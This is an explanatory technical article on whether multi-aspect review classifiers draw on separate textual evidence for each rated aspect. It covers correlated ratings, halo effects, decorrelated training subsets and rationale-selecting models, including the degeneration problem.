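# Do multi-aspect text classifiers learn separate evidence for each aspect?

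## The task, the data and three meanings of "distinct evidence"

A multi-aspect text classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that predicts several ratings from one text. The standard examples are reviews. A beer review comes with separate scores for look, smell, taste and feel in the mouth, and a hotel review comes with scores for the room, the location, the service and so on. Each of these is an aspect. Training adjusts the network until its predictions from whole reviews come close to the reviewers' scores. Some versions predict a class, such as positive or negative, and others predict a number. The word "classifier" covers both here.

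*An Interpretable and Uncertainty Aware Multi-Task Framework for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis* (2020) distinguishes this document-level task from sentence-level work, where a program judges the opinion about a particular term in a single sentence. With whole documents, the ratings come without labels showing which sentences belong to which aspect. The network may learn that division during training or predict the ratings without it, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

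### How the classifier is built

The usual design has a shared encoder, which turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers), and one small output unit per aspect, which turns that vector into a rating. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, describe a plain version. Their encoder goes through the review word by word and updates a running state, 200 numbers wide in each of two layers. The state after the last word, h, stands for the whole review. The predicted rating for aspect k is then

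ŷ_k = σ(w_k · h + b_k)

where w_k is a set of weights belonging to aspect k alone, b_k is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, to which Lei and colleagues had rescaled the star ratings. Training minimises the squared error summed over the aspects, Σ_k (ŷ_k − y_k)².

The outputs receive information about the text only through h, which is the same for every aspect, so the smell and taste outputs can differ only in how they weight the numbers in h. They can still use separate evidence if some directions in h encode what the review says about smell and others encode what it says about taste, because the smell weights can then use the smell directions and ignore the taste ones. But the training error depends only on the ratings, not on which part of the review they come from. Training therefore doesn't penalize a network whose smell output relies on the taste sentence,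 as long as the predicted ratings are accurate.

One alternative is to train a separate model for each aspect. Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019), in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, call this impractical because every model has to be trained, tuned and maintained. It is also only a partial solution. A model trained only on smell ratings no longer shares a vector with the taste model, but it still receives the whole review and can use the sentences about taste. Antognini and colleagues also tested an intermediate design, in which each aspect has its own encoder but all the encoders are trained together. *Learning Unsupervised Semantic Document Representation for Fine-grained Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2024) uses another, with one linear classifier per aspect on top of a document vector learned without any ratings.

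Another alternative is to give the network the aspect as an input. Yin, Song and Zhang (2017), in *Document-Level Multi-Aspect Sentiment Classification as Machine Comprehension*, objected that the shared-encoder design ignores the meaning of the aspect names. They described each aspect by 20 keywords, five chosen by hand and the rest by similarity to those. They treated the keywords as questions such as "How is the bed?" and used them to weight the words and sentences of the review, producing a different document vector for each aspect. This encourages the network to give more weight to the sentences about each aspect, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

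The design made little difference to accuracy. On hotel reviews with five possible ratings, the best single-aspect model that Yin and colleagues tested was right 44.7% of the time, the best shared-encoder model 44.9%, and their own model 46.6%. On beer reviews with ten possible ratings, the figures were 36.0%, 37.0% and 38.1%.

### Two collections of reviews

Most of the research uses the same two sources. One is a set of 1,586,259 beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, which McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. The reviews are by about 33,000 users, and each review includes ratings for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression.

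This collection became the standard test bed because a small part of it is annotated. In 1,000 reviews, containing 9,245 sentences, people marked the aspect that each sentence discusses. McAuley and colleagues first hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but their labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases, little better than guessing. They then recruited two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. The two worked independently for about 40 hours and reached a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for random labels and 1 for perfect agreement. With five labels, 0.93 means that the two agreed on about 94% of sentences. So the aspects are distinct enough for people who know the subject to tell them apart.

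Later researchers mostly use 994 of these reviews as a test set. Lei and colleagues did so, as did *EDUCE* (2019), which studies a network that groups words into concepts before predicting. Both say each sentence has one or more aspect labels, whereas McAuley and colleagues describe a single label per sentence. This difference affects scoring, because a model that selects "smells and tastes of coffee" for taste is penalized for a reasonable choice if the annotators labeled the sentence only as smell. Either way, the labels record what a sentence is about, not which words led the reviewer to give three stars instead of four.

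The hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor. In *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010) collected 235,793 of them over one month in 2009, with an overall rating and ratings from one to five stars for seven aspects: value, room, location, cleanliness, check-in, service and business service. They had no human sentence labels, so they assigned sentences to aspects by keywords, starting from a few seed words such as "room", "suite", "view" and "bed". By this method, only 780 reviews contained text on all seven aspects. The true number is surely higher, because keywords miss some relevant sentences, but it appears common for guests to rate an aspect that their review never mentions. No sentence in the review is about that aspect, so a classifier that predicts its rating well must be using other evidence.

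Models trained on BeerAdvocate can also have quite different tasks. Antognini and colleagues count three stars and above as positive. *A Variational Approach to Weakly Supervised Document-Level Multi-Aspect Sentiment Classification* (2019) discards three-star ratings as neutral. *Learning Unsupervised Semantic Document Representation* counts everything up to 3.5 as negative. A three-star rating for smell is therefore positive, discarded or negative depending on the paper, so scores from different papers cannot be compared without checking the labels. The hotel data vary too. Antognini and colleagues drew 140,000 reviews with five aspects from a much larger and later TripAdvisor collection.

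### Learning the aspects from ratings alone

Before anyone applied neural networks to these reviews, McAuley and colleagues showed that ratings by themselves contain a good deal of information about which sentence discusses what. Their model assigns each sentence to one aspect. For every aspect k, each word w has a weight θ for how strongly it signals that aspect, and a further weight φ for how well it fits each star rating of that aspect. Given the review's ratings v, the probability that sentence s discusses aspect k is proportional to

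exp Σ_{w in s} (θ_{k,w} + φ_{k,v_k,w})

The fitting procedure assigns every sentence to its most probable aspect, adjusts the weights to suit those assignments, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Initially, a sentence counts as being about taste only if it contains the word "taste", and likewise for the other aspects.

Ratings help the model learn which words belong to which aspect when they differ within a review. Suppose a reviewer gives two stars for feel and four for everything else. A complaint in that review is probably about feel, whatever words it uses, and over a million and a half reviews, the model gradually learns a separate vocabulary for each aspect from such cases. The model kept merging smell and taste, because people describe them in similar words and rate them alike, so McAuley and colleagues had to add a rule that every aspect gets at least one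 sentence per review.

With the rule in place, the model, trained without sentence labels, ranked beer sentences by aspect with a mean average precision of 0.76 (a score of 1 would put every relevant sentence ahead of all the others). When trained on sentence labels, a standard classifier reached 0.82 and the model reached 0.87.

McAuley and colleagues also predicted ratings from the text. A simple predictor trained on whole reviews learned "skunky" as one of the strongest signs of a one-star rating for every aspect, although the word describes a smell. Predicting each aspect only from its own sentences raised the error by 32%, because the ratings of different aspects rise and fall together and the restricted predictor could no longer use this. Own-aspect sentences helped only after the researchers added a term for how often pairs of ratings occur together. Better sentence labels hardly improved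 the predicted ratings, and a division of the text that human annotators would call wrong could serve about as well. This was an early sign that accurate predictions do not guarantee good evidence.

### One review, three classifiers

An invented example shows the difficulty. Take this beer review, with four stars each for look, smell and taste:

*Pours a clear, deep amber under a thick head. Fresh citrus and pine on the nose. The flavour is bright and nicely balanced.*

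Three classifiers rate the review in different ways. The matched classifier bases each rating on the sentence about that aspect. The tone classifier averages the sentiment of the whole review and gives every aspect the rounded result. The shifted classifier bases its look rating on the smell sentence, its smell rating on the taste sentence and its taste rating on the look sentence. All three correctly predict four stars for every aspect.

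To separate them, change the middle sentence to "Wet cardboard on the nose" and suppose that smell now deserves two stars.

| | Look | Smell | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings after the change | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Matched classifier | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Tone classifier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shifted classifier | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A test set contains some reviews like the changed one, and the tone and shifted classifiers lose points on those. But where most beers are good or bad all round, such reviews are rare, so the loss in overall accuracy is small. Antognini and colleagues measured something close to this loss. They trained a model to predict only the majority sentiment of a review and used that one answer for all the aspects. On beer it reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 100 as perfect) of 73.0, against 76.5 for a shared encoder with separate outputs.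 On hotels the scores were 85.9 and 90.3. Part of the gap may exist because the majority-sentiment model is a simpler, linear one.

Some error measures even favor the tone classifier. Wang and colleagues describe a review whose true aspect ratings are 3, 4 and 5. A guess of 4, 4, 4 has a mean squared error of 0.67, while a guess of 2, 3, 4 has an error of 1, even though it gets every difference between the aspects right. In their experiments, the method with the lowest squared error, 0.588, was also the worst at ordering the aspects within a review, with a correlation of 0.136 against 0.464 for their own method.

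Scoring the order of aspect ratings within a review is a better test and would expose both faulty classifiers in the example, but it still measures only outputs. In the pub reviews that McAuley and colleagues collected, price ratings tend to be low where food ratings are high. A classifier could predict that difference by lowering the price rating whenever the review praises the food, without using anything the review says about price.

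### Three questions

"Distinct evidence" should mean parts of the text, or features inside the network, that affect the prediction for one aspect and not the others. Researchers have tested at least three different claims under that name.

**Does the model point to different words for each aspect?** Many models can highlight words for each aspect. Highlighting the same words for smell and taste is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove a fault, because one word can be relevant to several aspects. Antognini and colleagues give the example "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", where "room" is relevant to room, cleanliness and location.

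**Do those words drive the prediction?** If a separate component were added to the tone classifier to find and highlight the smell sentence, the highlights would be correct, but the smell rating would still come from the overall tone of the review.

**Does the feature that the model uses match the intended concept?** The shifted classifier meets the other two criteria. It uses a different sentence for each aspect, and each sentence determines its rating, so its evidence is technically distinct, but that evidence is about the wrong things. A mismatch can also occur when the classifier uses the right sentence. McAuley and colleagues found that "corn" had become associated with two-star ratings for smell and taste. They attribute this to cheap mass-market beers, which use corn in place of barley and account for many of the poor reviews in the collection. A classifier that lowers the smell rating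 because the smell sentence contains "corn" is using the right sentence, but it may have learned something closer to "cheap beer" than to "smells bad".

Each available method can establish only some of this. Human annotation can show whether the highlighted words lie in sentences about the right aspect, but not that the network used them. Ablation removes words or internal units and measures how the prediction changes, so it gives direct evidence of what drives the output. Attribution scores each word's contribution to each rating, so it can compare aspects word by word, to the extent that the scores match what ablation would find. Counterfactual edits rewrite what a review says about one aspect and leave the rest alone. They show which ratings change when, for example, only the smell is different, so they come closest to testing the intended concept. Probes, which are small classifiers trained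 on the network's hidden vector, can show that the vector contains information about smell separate from taste, but not that the smell output uses it.

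## Why correlated ratings reward the use of other aspects' words

A classifier that predicts a beer's smell rating from the sentence about its taste loses little accuracy if beers that smell good also tend to taste good. The loss is smaller when aspect ratings are more strongly correlated, and they are strongly correlated in the datasets that researchers use most.

### How strong the correlation is

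The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for ratings with no linear relation and 1 (or 100%) for ratings that rise and fall in exact proportion. For BeerAdvocate, Lei and colleagues report an average of 63.5% between pairs of ratings, including the overall score, and a maximum of 79.1%, between taste and the overall score. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in one rating that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Without using the review's text, such a prediction accounts for about 40% of the variation at the average correlation and about 63% for taste and the overall score.

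Antognini and colleagues left out the overall score and found an average correlation of 71.8% among the four beer aspects, with a maximum of 73.4%. For the five hotel aspects, the average was 63.0% and the maximum 86.5%. The two beer averages are hard to reconcile. If both are simple averages over pairs, the four pairs that involve the overall score would have to average about 51%, even though one of them has the 79.1% correlation. The two teams probably calculated the correlation in different ways, so the second digit of these figures is not very reliable.

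McAuley and colleagues report an average correlation between aspect ratings of only 0.29 for pub reviews, compared with 0.64 for BeerAdvocate, 0.66 for a second beer site, 0.65 for toys and 0.74 for audiobooks. Separate evidence would be easier to look for in the pub collection, but it has 18,350 reviews, against almost 1.6 million for beer.

### Good beer or a good mood

Some of the correlation surely comes from the beer itself, because a brewer who takes care over the ingredients is likely to get both the smell and the taste right. But some of it may come from the reviewer.

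Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, drew on a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations. Ratings of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were very highly and very evenly correlated. Real links between traits should be stronger for some pairs than for others, whereas a general impression raises all the correlations alike. Thorndike concluded that the raters tended "to think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior" and let this feeling influence each separate judgment. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Soper and Piepkorn (2018), in *Halo Effect Contamination in Assessments of Web Interface Design*, report that Thorndike then examined superiors' ratings of military officers and found a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique.

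The beer ratings look suspicious in the same way. The six pairs that Antognini and colleagues measured have an average correlation of 71.8% and a maximum of 73.4%, so none can be below about 64%. The correlations between hotel ratings vary more.

Still, correlations can't prove a halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average, and that only an experiment can settle the matter. They had 118 students watch one of two interviews with the same instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent, who was warm and friendly in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students also rated his mannerisms and accent much lower in the cold version. He might simply have smiled more when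 playing the warm teacher, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions.

The students had seen and heard the instructor, so they were not just guessing at things they didn't know. Most of those asked denied that their liking for him had affected their ratings. Beer reviewers might likewise say, sincerely but wrongly, that their smell score reflected only the smell. Hotel guests may also be guessing, since many rate aspects that they never mention and may hardly have noticed.

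The halo effect also applies to products. Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann's *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* describes it as well known and reviews evidence from consumer research. Soper and Piepkorn asked 1,230 people to judge the interface design of websites whose text agreed or disagreed with their views on abortion, immigration or gun control. Their judgments of the design shifted depending on whether they agreed with the text, particularly among men. None of these experiments used beer or hotel reviews, so they can't show how much of the 63.5% is due to the halo effect.

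The distinction matters because the ratings are also the training labels. Soper and Piepkorn model a rating as depending on the true value of the trait, a distortion from the rater's overall attitude, and random variation between raters. If the distortion is present, the label itself departs from the intended concept. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that smell and taste are unrelated qualities with equal variance, and that a reviewer adds to each rating 0.4 times the average of the two. The smell rating is then

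1.2 × smell + 0.2 × taste

and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.32, although the qualities have none. A classifier that understood every sentence perfectly would still need the taste sentence to predict the smell rating. If it ignored taste, it would be closer to what "smell" is supposed to mean, and it would score worse.

### Two noisy signals

Using words about other aspects improves a classifier's predictions even without a halo effect, as long as the ratings are correlated and the text is an imperfect guide to them. The following small model is an invented illustration, not a result from the literature.

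Let y₁ and y₂ be the smell and taste ratings, measured from their averages and scaled to have variance 1, with correlation r. The review provides a signal for each:

s₁ = y₁ + e₁ and s₂ = y₂ + e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent of the ratings and of each other, and each has variance v. They stand for whatever makes a sentence a poor guide to the stars, such as vague wording, irony, or reviewers who mean different things by "nice". A linear classifier predicts the smell rating as a·s₁ + b·s₂, where b measures its reliance on the taste sentence. The weights that minimize the expected squared error satisfy two equations:

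a(1 + v) + b·r = 1

a·r + b(1 + v) = r

The solution is

a = (1 + v − r²) / ((1 + v)² − r²)

b = r·v / ((1 + v)² − r²)

When r = 0.635, the beer average, and v = 0.5, the weights are 0.594 for the smell signal and 0.172 for the taste signal, and the mean squared error is 0.297. A classifier that uses only the smell signal does best with a weight of 0.667, which gives an error of 0.333, about 12% higher.

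For a review with a smell signal of +1 and a taste signal of −2, the more accurate classifier predicts 0.25 for smell, and the one that uses only the smell signal predicts 0.67. By the standard used in training, 0.25 is the better prediction, because praise for a beer's smell is weaker evidence of a high smell score when the reviewer disliked the taste. But someone who wants to know what the reviewer wrote about smell gets a prediction that the taste sentence has lowered by more than half.

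If the review doesn't mention smell, there is no better evidence than the taste signal, and the best weight on that signal is r/(1 + v), or 0.423.

The table gives the best weights for some other values. The correlation of 0.29 is the average for pubs, and 0.865 is the highest for a pair of hotel aspects.

| Correlation r | Noise v | Weight on own signal | Weight on other signal | Error with both signals | Error with own signal only |
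|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.067 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| 0.635 | 0.1 | 0.864 | 0.079 | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| 0.635 | 0.5 | 0.594 | 0.172 | 0.297 | 0.333 |
| 0.635 | 2 | 0.302 | 0.148 | 0.604 | 0.667 |
| 0.865 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.288 | 0.250 | 0.333 |

The numerator of b is r·v, so the reliance on taste disappears only if the ratings are uncorrelated (r = 0) or the smell sentence reveals the smell rating exactly (v = 0). Real reviews meet neither condition, so training for accuracy favors some cross-aspect reliance. As the text gets noisier, the weight on the taste signal grows relative to the weight on the smell signal, and the ratio of taste to smell approaches r.

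Similarly, in ratings without any text, other aspects are most useful when the direct evidence is poor. Sahoo's *Experiments with Multi-component Rating Collaborative Filtering for Improved Recommendation* describes a system that recommends films from users' separate scores for aspects such as story, acting, visuals and direction. Using several scores improved the recommendations when the system had very little data to learn from, but added little when it had plenty.

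This account also fits the finding by McAuley and colleagues that restricting each aspect to its own sentences helped only when the model also had a term for pairs of ratings. The term alone cut the error on whole reviews by 23%, and adding the restriction cut it by a further 22%. In that design, the taste sentence could affect the smell rating only through the taste rating, where a researcher can measure the influence.

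### What the two-signal model leaves out

The model has only two ratings. If it had five, with every pair correlated at 0.635 and the same noise, the weight on the aspect's own signal would fall to 0.513, and each of the other four signals would get 0.091, or 0.363 in total. Using only the aspect's own signal would then raise the error by 30% instead of 12%.

More seriously, the model ignores the fact that one person writes the whole review. A reviewer who gushes about everything makes the smell and taste sentences misleading in the same direction, so their errors are not independent. If the errors have correlation ρ, the numerator of b becomes v(r − ρ). The reliance on taste shrinks as ρ grows, disappears when ρ equals r, and turns negative beyond that. The classifier is then using the taste sentence to estimate how much the reviewer exaggerates. This is still cross-aspect reliance, but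 praise for taste now lowers the predicted smell rating, so a test that looked only for smell ratings rising with praise for taste would miss it.

The two weights are also fixed, whereas a neural network can weigh sentences differently in each review. It might use the taste sentence to predict the smell rating only when the smell sentence is missing or vague. Such a network would appear to use separate evidence for each aspect in reviews that discuss every aspect plainly, but much less so in short ones. Another assumption is that the classifier can already tell which aspect each sentence discusses. A real network has to learn this from the ratings, and ratings that nearly always agree offer few examples to learn it from. It could therefore rely on the general tone more than the best weights would justify, though the formula doesn't show that it must.

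The formula describes the best predictor for one fixed correlation. If a classifier learns its weights on ordinary reviews, where r = 0.635, and is then tested on reviews in which smell and taste are uncorrelated, its error rises from 0.297 to 0.386. A classifier that uses only the smell signal has an error of 0.333 in both cases, so it becomes the more accurate of the two when the correlation disappears.

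### Reviews in which the aspects disagree

Because the correlation creates the incentive, several researchers have tried to remove the correlation by choosing which reviews to train on. Lei and colleagues worried that a model trained on the full beer collection would be "confused" by the correlated ratings. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression to predict its rating from the other four. They selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors and stopped when adding more would have sharply raised the correlation within the selection. The decorrelated subset for each aspect contained about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, or 5% to 6% of the collection.

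Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a simpler rule on roughly 870,000 TripAdvisor reviews. For each of four aspects (value, rooms, service and location), they kept the 50,000 reviews (also a little under 6% of the total) whose score for that aspect was furthest from the mean of the other aspects.

Both rules discard the review with four stars for everything and keep the one with two stars for service and five for the rest, but they affect the correlation differently. Suppose again that there are just two ratings, normally distributed with a correlation of 0.635. Keeping the 5% of reviews with the largest regression errors lowers the correlation to about 0.33. It stays positive because the selection ignores the direction of the error, so a better taste still goes with a better smell on average, but with much more scatter.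 Keeping the 5% with the largest difference between the two ratings lowers the correlation to about −0.11, so a complaint about taste becomes weak evidence of a good smell.

The real subsets also retain some correlation. Antognini and colleagues report an average correlation of 27.2% in the decorrelated beer reviews they took from earlier work. But the incentive to use other aspects' words falls by more than the remaining correlation suggests. In the two-rating example, selecting by regression error raises the best weight on the aspect's own signal from 0.594 to 0.87 and lowers the weight on the other from 0.172 to 0.05. Most of the change occurs because the selected smell ratings vary far more than ordinary ones, so the same amount of noise in the smell sentence does less harm.

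That benefit depends on the selected reviews being as informative as the rest, and they may not be. A reviewer who loved a beer but hated its smell will probably say so plainly, which makes the evidence easier to find than in an ordinary review. But a reviewer who clicked the wrong star also produces a large prediction error, so the selection is likely to pick out mistaken ratings too.

Accuracy on such reviews can be poor. Li and colleagues trained a standard recurrent network on the hotel task, with five possible ratings, and it predicted the correct rating 51.4% of the time for location, 37.5% for service, 30.5% for value and 29.8% for rooms. A much simpler model based on single words and word pairs did better on all four, with 46.1% for value and 41.1% for rooms. Without scores for the same models on unselected reviews, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from losing the correlation.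 But the words the network uses to rate rooms are of limited interest when it gets fewer than a third of those ratings right.

The selection also drops some of the aspects most relevant to the question. Lei and colleagues left out taste because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 50% even in the selected reviews. Antognini and colleagues report that other researchers have excluded room and value from the hotel data for similar reasons. A classifier benefits most from using evidence about other aspects when it predicts ratings like these, so the published results come mostly from the easier cases.

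Because each decorrelated subset suits only one aspect, researchers train a separate model on each. If the smell model selects the right words, this shows that a network can learn to find the smell evidence when the ratings are decorrelated. It does not show whether a multi-aspect classifier trained on ordinary reviews does so. Antognini and colleagues object that decorrelated subsets do not reflect the real distribution of ratings, so they keep all the reviews and change the training method instead.

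For a classifier already in use, the selected reviews are more useful as a test set. If the classifier was trained on all the reviews and its accuracy for smell drops sharply on those where the smell rating differs from the others, it was probably relying on the other aspects. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because mistaken ratings would lower any classifier's score on those reviews, even if it used only the smell sentences.

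## Selecting words for one aspect at a time

An ordinary classifier can highlight words after making a prediction, but the prediction may not have depended on them. Lei and colleagues used their decorrelated beer reviews to train a model that first selects some of the words and then predicts the rating from those words alone.

The model consists of two networks. The generator reads the whole review and selects words from it, which together are called the rationale. The predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, receives only the rationale and outputs the rating. The training data contain only reviews and star ratings, so the generator has no examples of good rationales to learn from.

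Researchers still use this design. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, prefer it to methods that explain a finished network, because the selected words are certain to be the ones the predictor used. But this guarantee doesn't cover the generator, which processes the whole review and can convey information through its choice of words.

### Training the two networks together

For each word t in the review x, the generator outputs the probability that z_t = 1, meaning that the word is part of the rationale. The generator is a recurrent network that reads the review in both directions, so the probability for "nice" can depend on whether the surrounding words describe the foam or the aftertaste. In the simpler version, the generator chooses each word independently of the others, given the review. In the recurrent version, each choice also depends on the earlier ones, which makes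 it easier to select whole phrases.

A selection z has a cost, which training tries to reduce. For a single aspect with true rating y and predicted rating ŷ(z), the cost is

cost(z) = (ŷ(z) − y)² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a penalty of λ₁ for each selected word, and the third adds a penalty of λ₂ each time the selection starts or stops.

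Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and made λ₂ twice as large. With λ₁ = 0.0003, a ten-word phrase in the middle of a review incurs a penalty of 0.0042, made up of 0.003 for its length and 0.0012 for its two ends. Ten isolated words incur the same penalty for length but have twenty ends, so their total is 0.015. Their best network using full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, which corresponds to an error of roughly half a star on the five-star scale. Isolated words therefore rarely reduce the error enough to offset their penalty, and even within a phrase, an extra word has to reduce the squared error by more than 0.0003.

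Ideally, training would minimize the average cost over all the selections that the generator might make. But a review of average length has 145 words and therefore 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, more than 10⁴³. So at each step, the training program samples a few selections, computes the predictor's error on each, and averages

cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

where θ stands for the generator's weights. It then adjusts the weights in the opposite direction, which makes expensive selections less probable and leaves more probability for cheap ones. The predictor learns from the same samples in the usual way.

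Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem, because the generator needs an accurate predictor to learn which words matter, but the predictor only becomes accurate by training on sensible selections. In Lei and colleagues' training curves for smell, precision was low for the first few passes through the data and then rose steeply. The recurrent generator learned faster, but both versions reached about the same precision.

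### How often the words are about the right aspect

Rationale precision is the share of selected words that lie in sentences the annotators marked as being about the aspect. Words chosen at random would have a precision roughly equal to the share of all words that lie in such sentences. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share is 18.5% for appearance, 15.6% for smell and 12.4% for palate, the feel of the beer in the mouth. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) measured a precision of 17.75% for random selection on appearance, close to the expected 18.5%.

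Lei and colleagues compared their generators with a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler linear model based on single words and word pairs, and a neural network with attention, which gives each word a weight when combining the words into a prediction. They took the features with the largest weights from the SVM and the words with the largest weights from the attention model, although researchers dispute how far attention weights show what drives a prediction. All the models selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

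| Rationale precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words annotated (random selection) | 18.5 | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| SVM on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator with independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent generator | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The generator's precision is five to six times that of random selection. For smell, the SVM is barely better than random selection, probably because its strongest features are general words of praise and complaint, which can occur in any sentence. The network learned from the smell ratings alone which sentences discuss smell.

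Palate has the lowest score partly because of the training method. Sampling gives a noisy estimate of how to change the generator. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) avoid this in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* by replacing the yes-or-no choice for each word with a random number between 0 and 1 that has a substantial chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. They draw a number k between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose shape the generator controls, stretch it to −0.1 + 1.2k, and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A k of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, which removes the word, while a k of 0.95 becomes 1, which keeps it, and a k of 0.5 passes it on at half strength. Small changes in the generator now lead to small changes in the prediction, so ordinary gradient training works. The method can also target a chosen percentage of selected words.

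Bastings and colleagues' model selected the same share of words and reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Their re-implementation of the earlier model scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%, close to the original figures, so the nine-point gain for palate is probably real.

These scores are less informative than they look because the annotations mark whole sentences. A generator that selected only "aroma is what I think" from a sentence about smell would have perfect precision without selecting any opinion. Precision also doesn't measure how much relevant text the rationale leaves out. If 7% of the words are selected with 95.1% precision, and 15.6% of the words are about smell, the rationale covers only about 43% of the text about smell, and the words it misses may be filler or evidence.

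The results also come from favorable conditions, with a separate model for each aspect, decorrelated reviews and no taste ratings to predict. Lei and colleagues also trained one version to predict all the aspects at once, but it selects one set of words for all of them, and they report only its prediction error. So the high precision is not evidence that a joint classifier trained on ordinary reviews uses the right words for each aspect.

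### When the selection becomes a code

If the generator can predict the rating from the full review, it could select a full stop from every good review and a comma from every bad one. The predictor would only have to learn that a full stop means a high rating. The error would be small and the rationale a single symbol long, so the training loss would be close to its minimum even though the rationale explains nothing. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration. In their example, the rationale is the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one.

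This can happen in practice. Liu and colleagues show a trained model selecting only a full stop from a positive review of a beer's appearance, though they say they picked the example for effect. In a subtler case, Yu and colleagues cut the reviews down to the passage about appearance and trained the original model with tight limits on rationale length. It tended to select color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most descriptions of appearance begin with the color, so the generator could use some colors to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. The model was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the whole passage.

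Yu and colleagues treat the color words as a clue but not proof. Color could be real evidence if, for instance, most pale beers in the collection are cheap lagers with poor ratings. But rationale precision wouldn't reveal the problem either way, because the color words are in the right sentences.

The same loophole could hide a model's reliance on other aspects. Suppose a smell model selected "fresh citrus" when the review praises the taste and "on the nose" when it doesn't. Every selected word would come from the smell sentence, so precision would be 100%, but the predicted rating would depend on the taste. Such a code would help prediction little on decorrelated reviews but more on ordinary ones, so high precision on ordinary reviews would be weaker evidence that a model ignores other aspects.

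To prevent degeneration, Yu and colleagues added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the rating from the words that the generator left out. If the rationale is only a full stop, the leftover text still contains all the evidence, and the complement predictor does well. The generator then pays a penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the leftover words are worse for prediction than the rationale by at least h. Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale which is short, sufficient for the prediction and leaves little useful evidence behind would minimize the full training objective. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a rationale.

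They tested the idea on appearance, with ratings reduced to positive and negative. They also tried a generator they call introspective, which first predicts the rating from the full review and then uses that prediction to select words. This should make a code easier to learn, because the generator already has a predicted rating to pass on.

| Model | Accuracy (%), 10% of words | Precision (%), 10% of words | Accuracy (%), 20% of words | Recall (%), 20% of words |
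|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.7 | 17.8 | 72.3 | 19.8 |
| Original design | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| Original with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 59.6 |
| Introspective with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 79.4 |

Recall is the share of annotated words that the model selected. The introspective generator without the complement predictor has the best accuracy in the table, almost equal to the 87.6% of a classifier that reads the full text. Anyone choosing a model by accuracy would therefore pick this one, even though its rationales are much worse than those of the original design.

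An experiment on the passages about appearance makes a code the likely explanation. The introspective model selected about eight words per passage, and its predictor was right 87.0% of the time, almost as often as a classifier that read the whole passage (87.1%). Yu and colleagues then trained a separate predictor on the leftover words, and it reached 85.8%. When they removed random words instead, accuracy from the remaining text was only 83.1%, so the selected words contained, if anything, less of the evidence than random ones. When they added the complement predictor to training, accuracy from the leftover words fell to 73.6%, while the main predictor still reached 85.3%.

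However, the remedy could backfire on ordinary reviews, where the taste sentence helps to predict the smell rating. If the smell rationale omits that sentence, the complement predictor can use it, so the generator can reduce its penalty by including it. A smell rationale that leaves out no useful evidence must therefore include words about other aspects. Yu and colleagues used the same less correlated data as Lei and colleagues, where this effect should be small.

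### Correlations that the generator adds

The decorrelated subsets deal with misleading correlations in the data, but Liu and colleagues point out that the selection process can create new ones. Full stops occur in positive and negative reviews alike, so they don't help predict the rating. But suppose that, early in training, the generator happens to select a full stop from 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. If there are equal numbers of each, 80% of the reviews from which it selected a full stop are positive. The predictor learns this pattern, and its success rewards the generator for making the pattern stronger.

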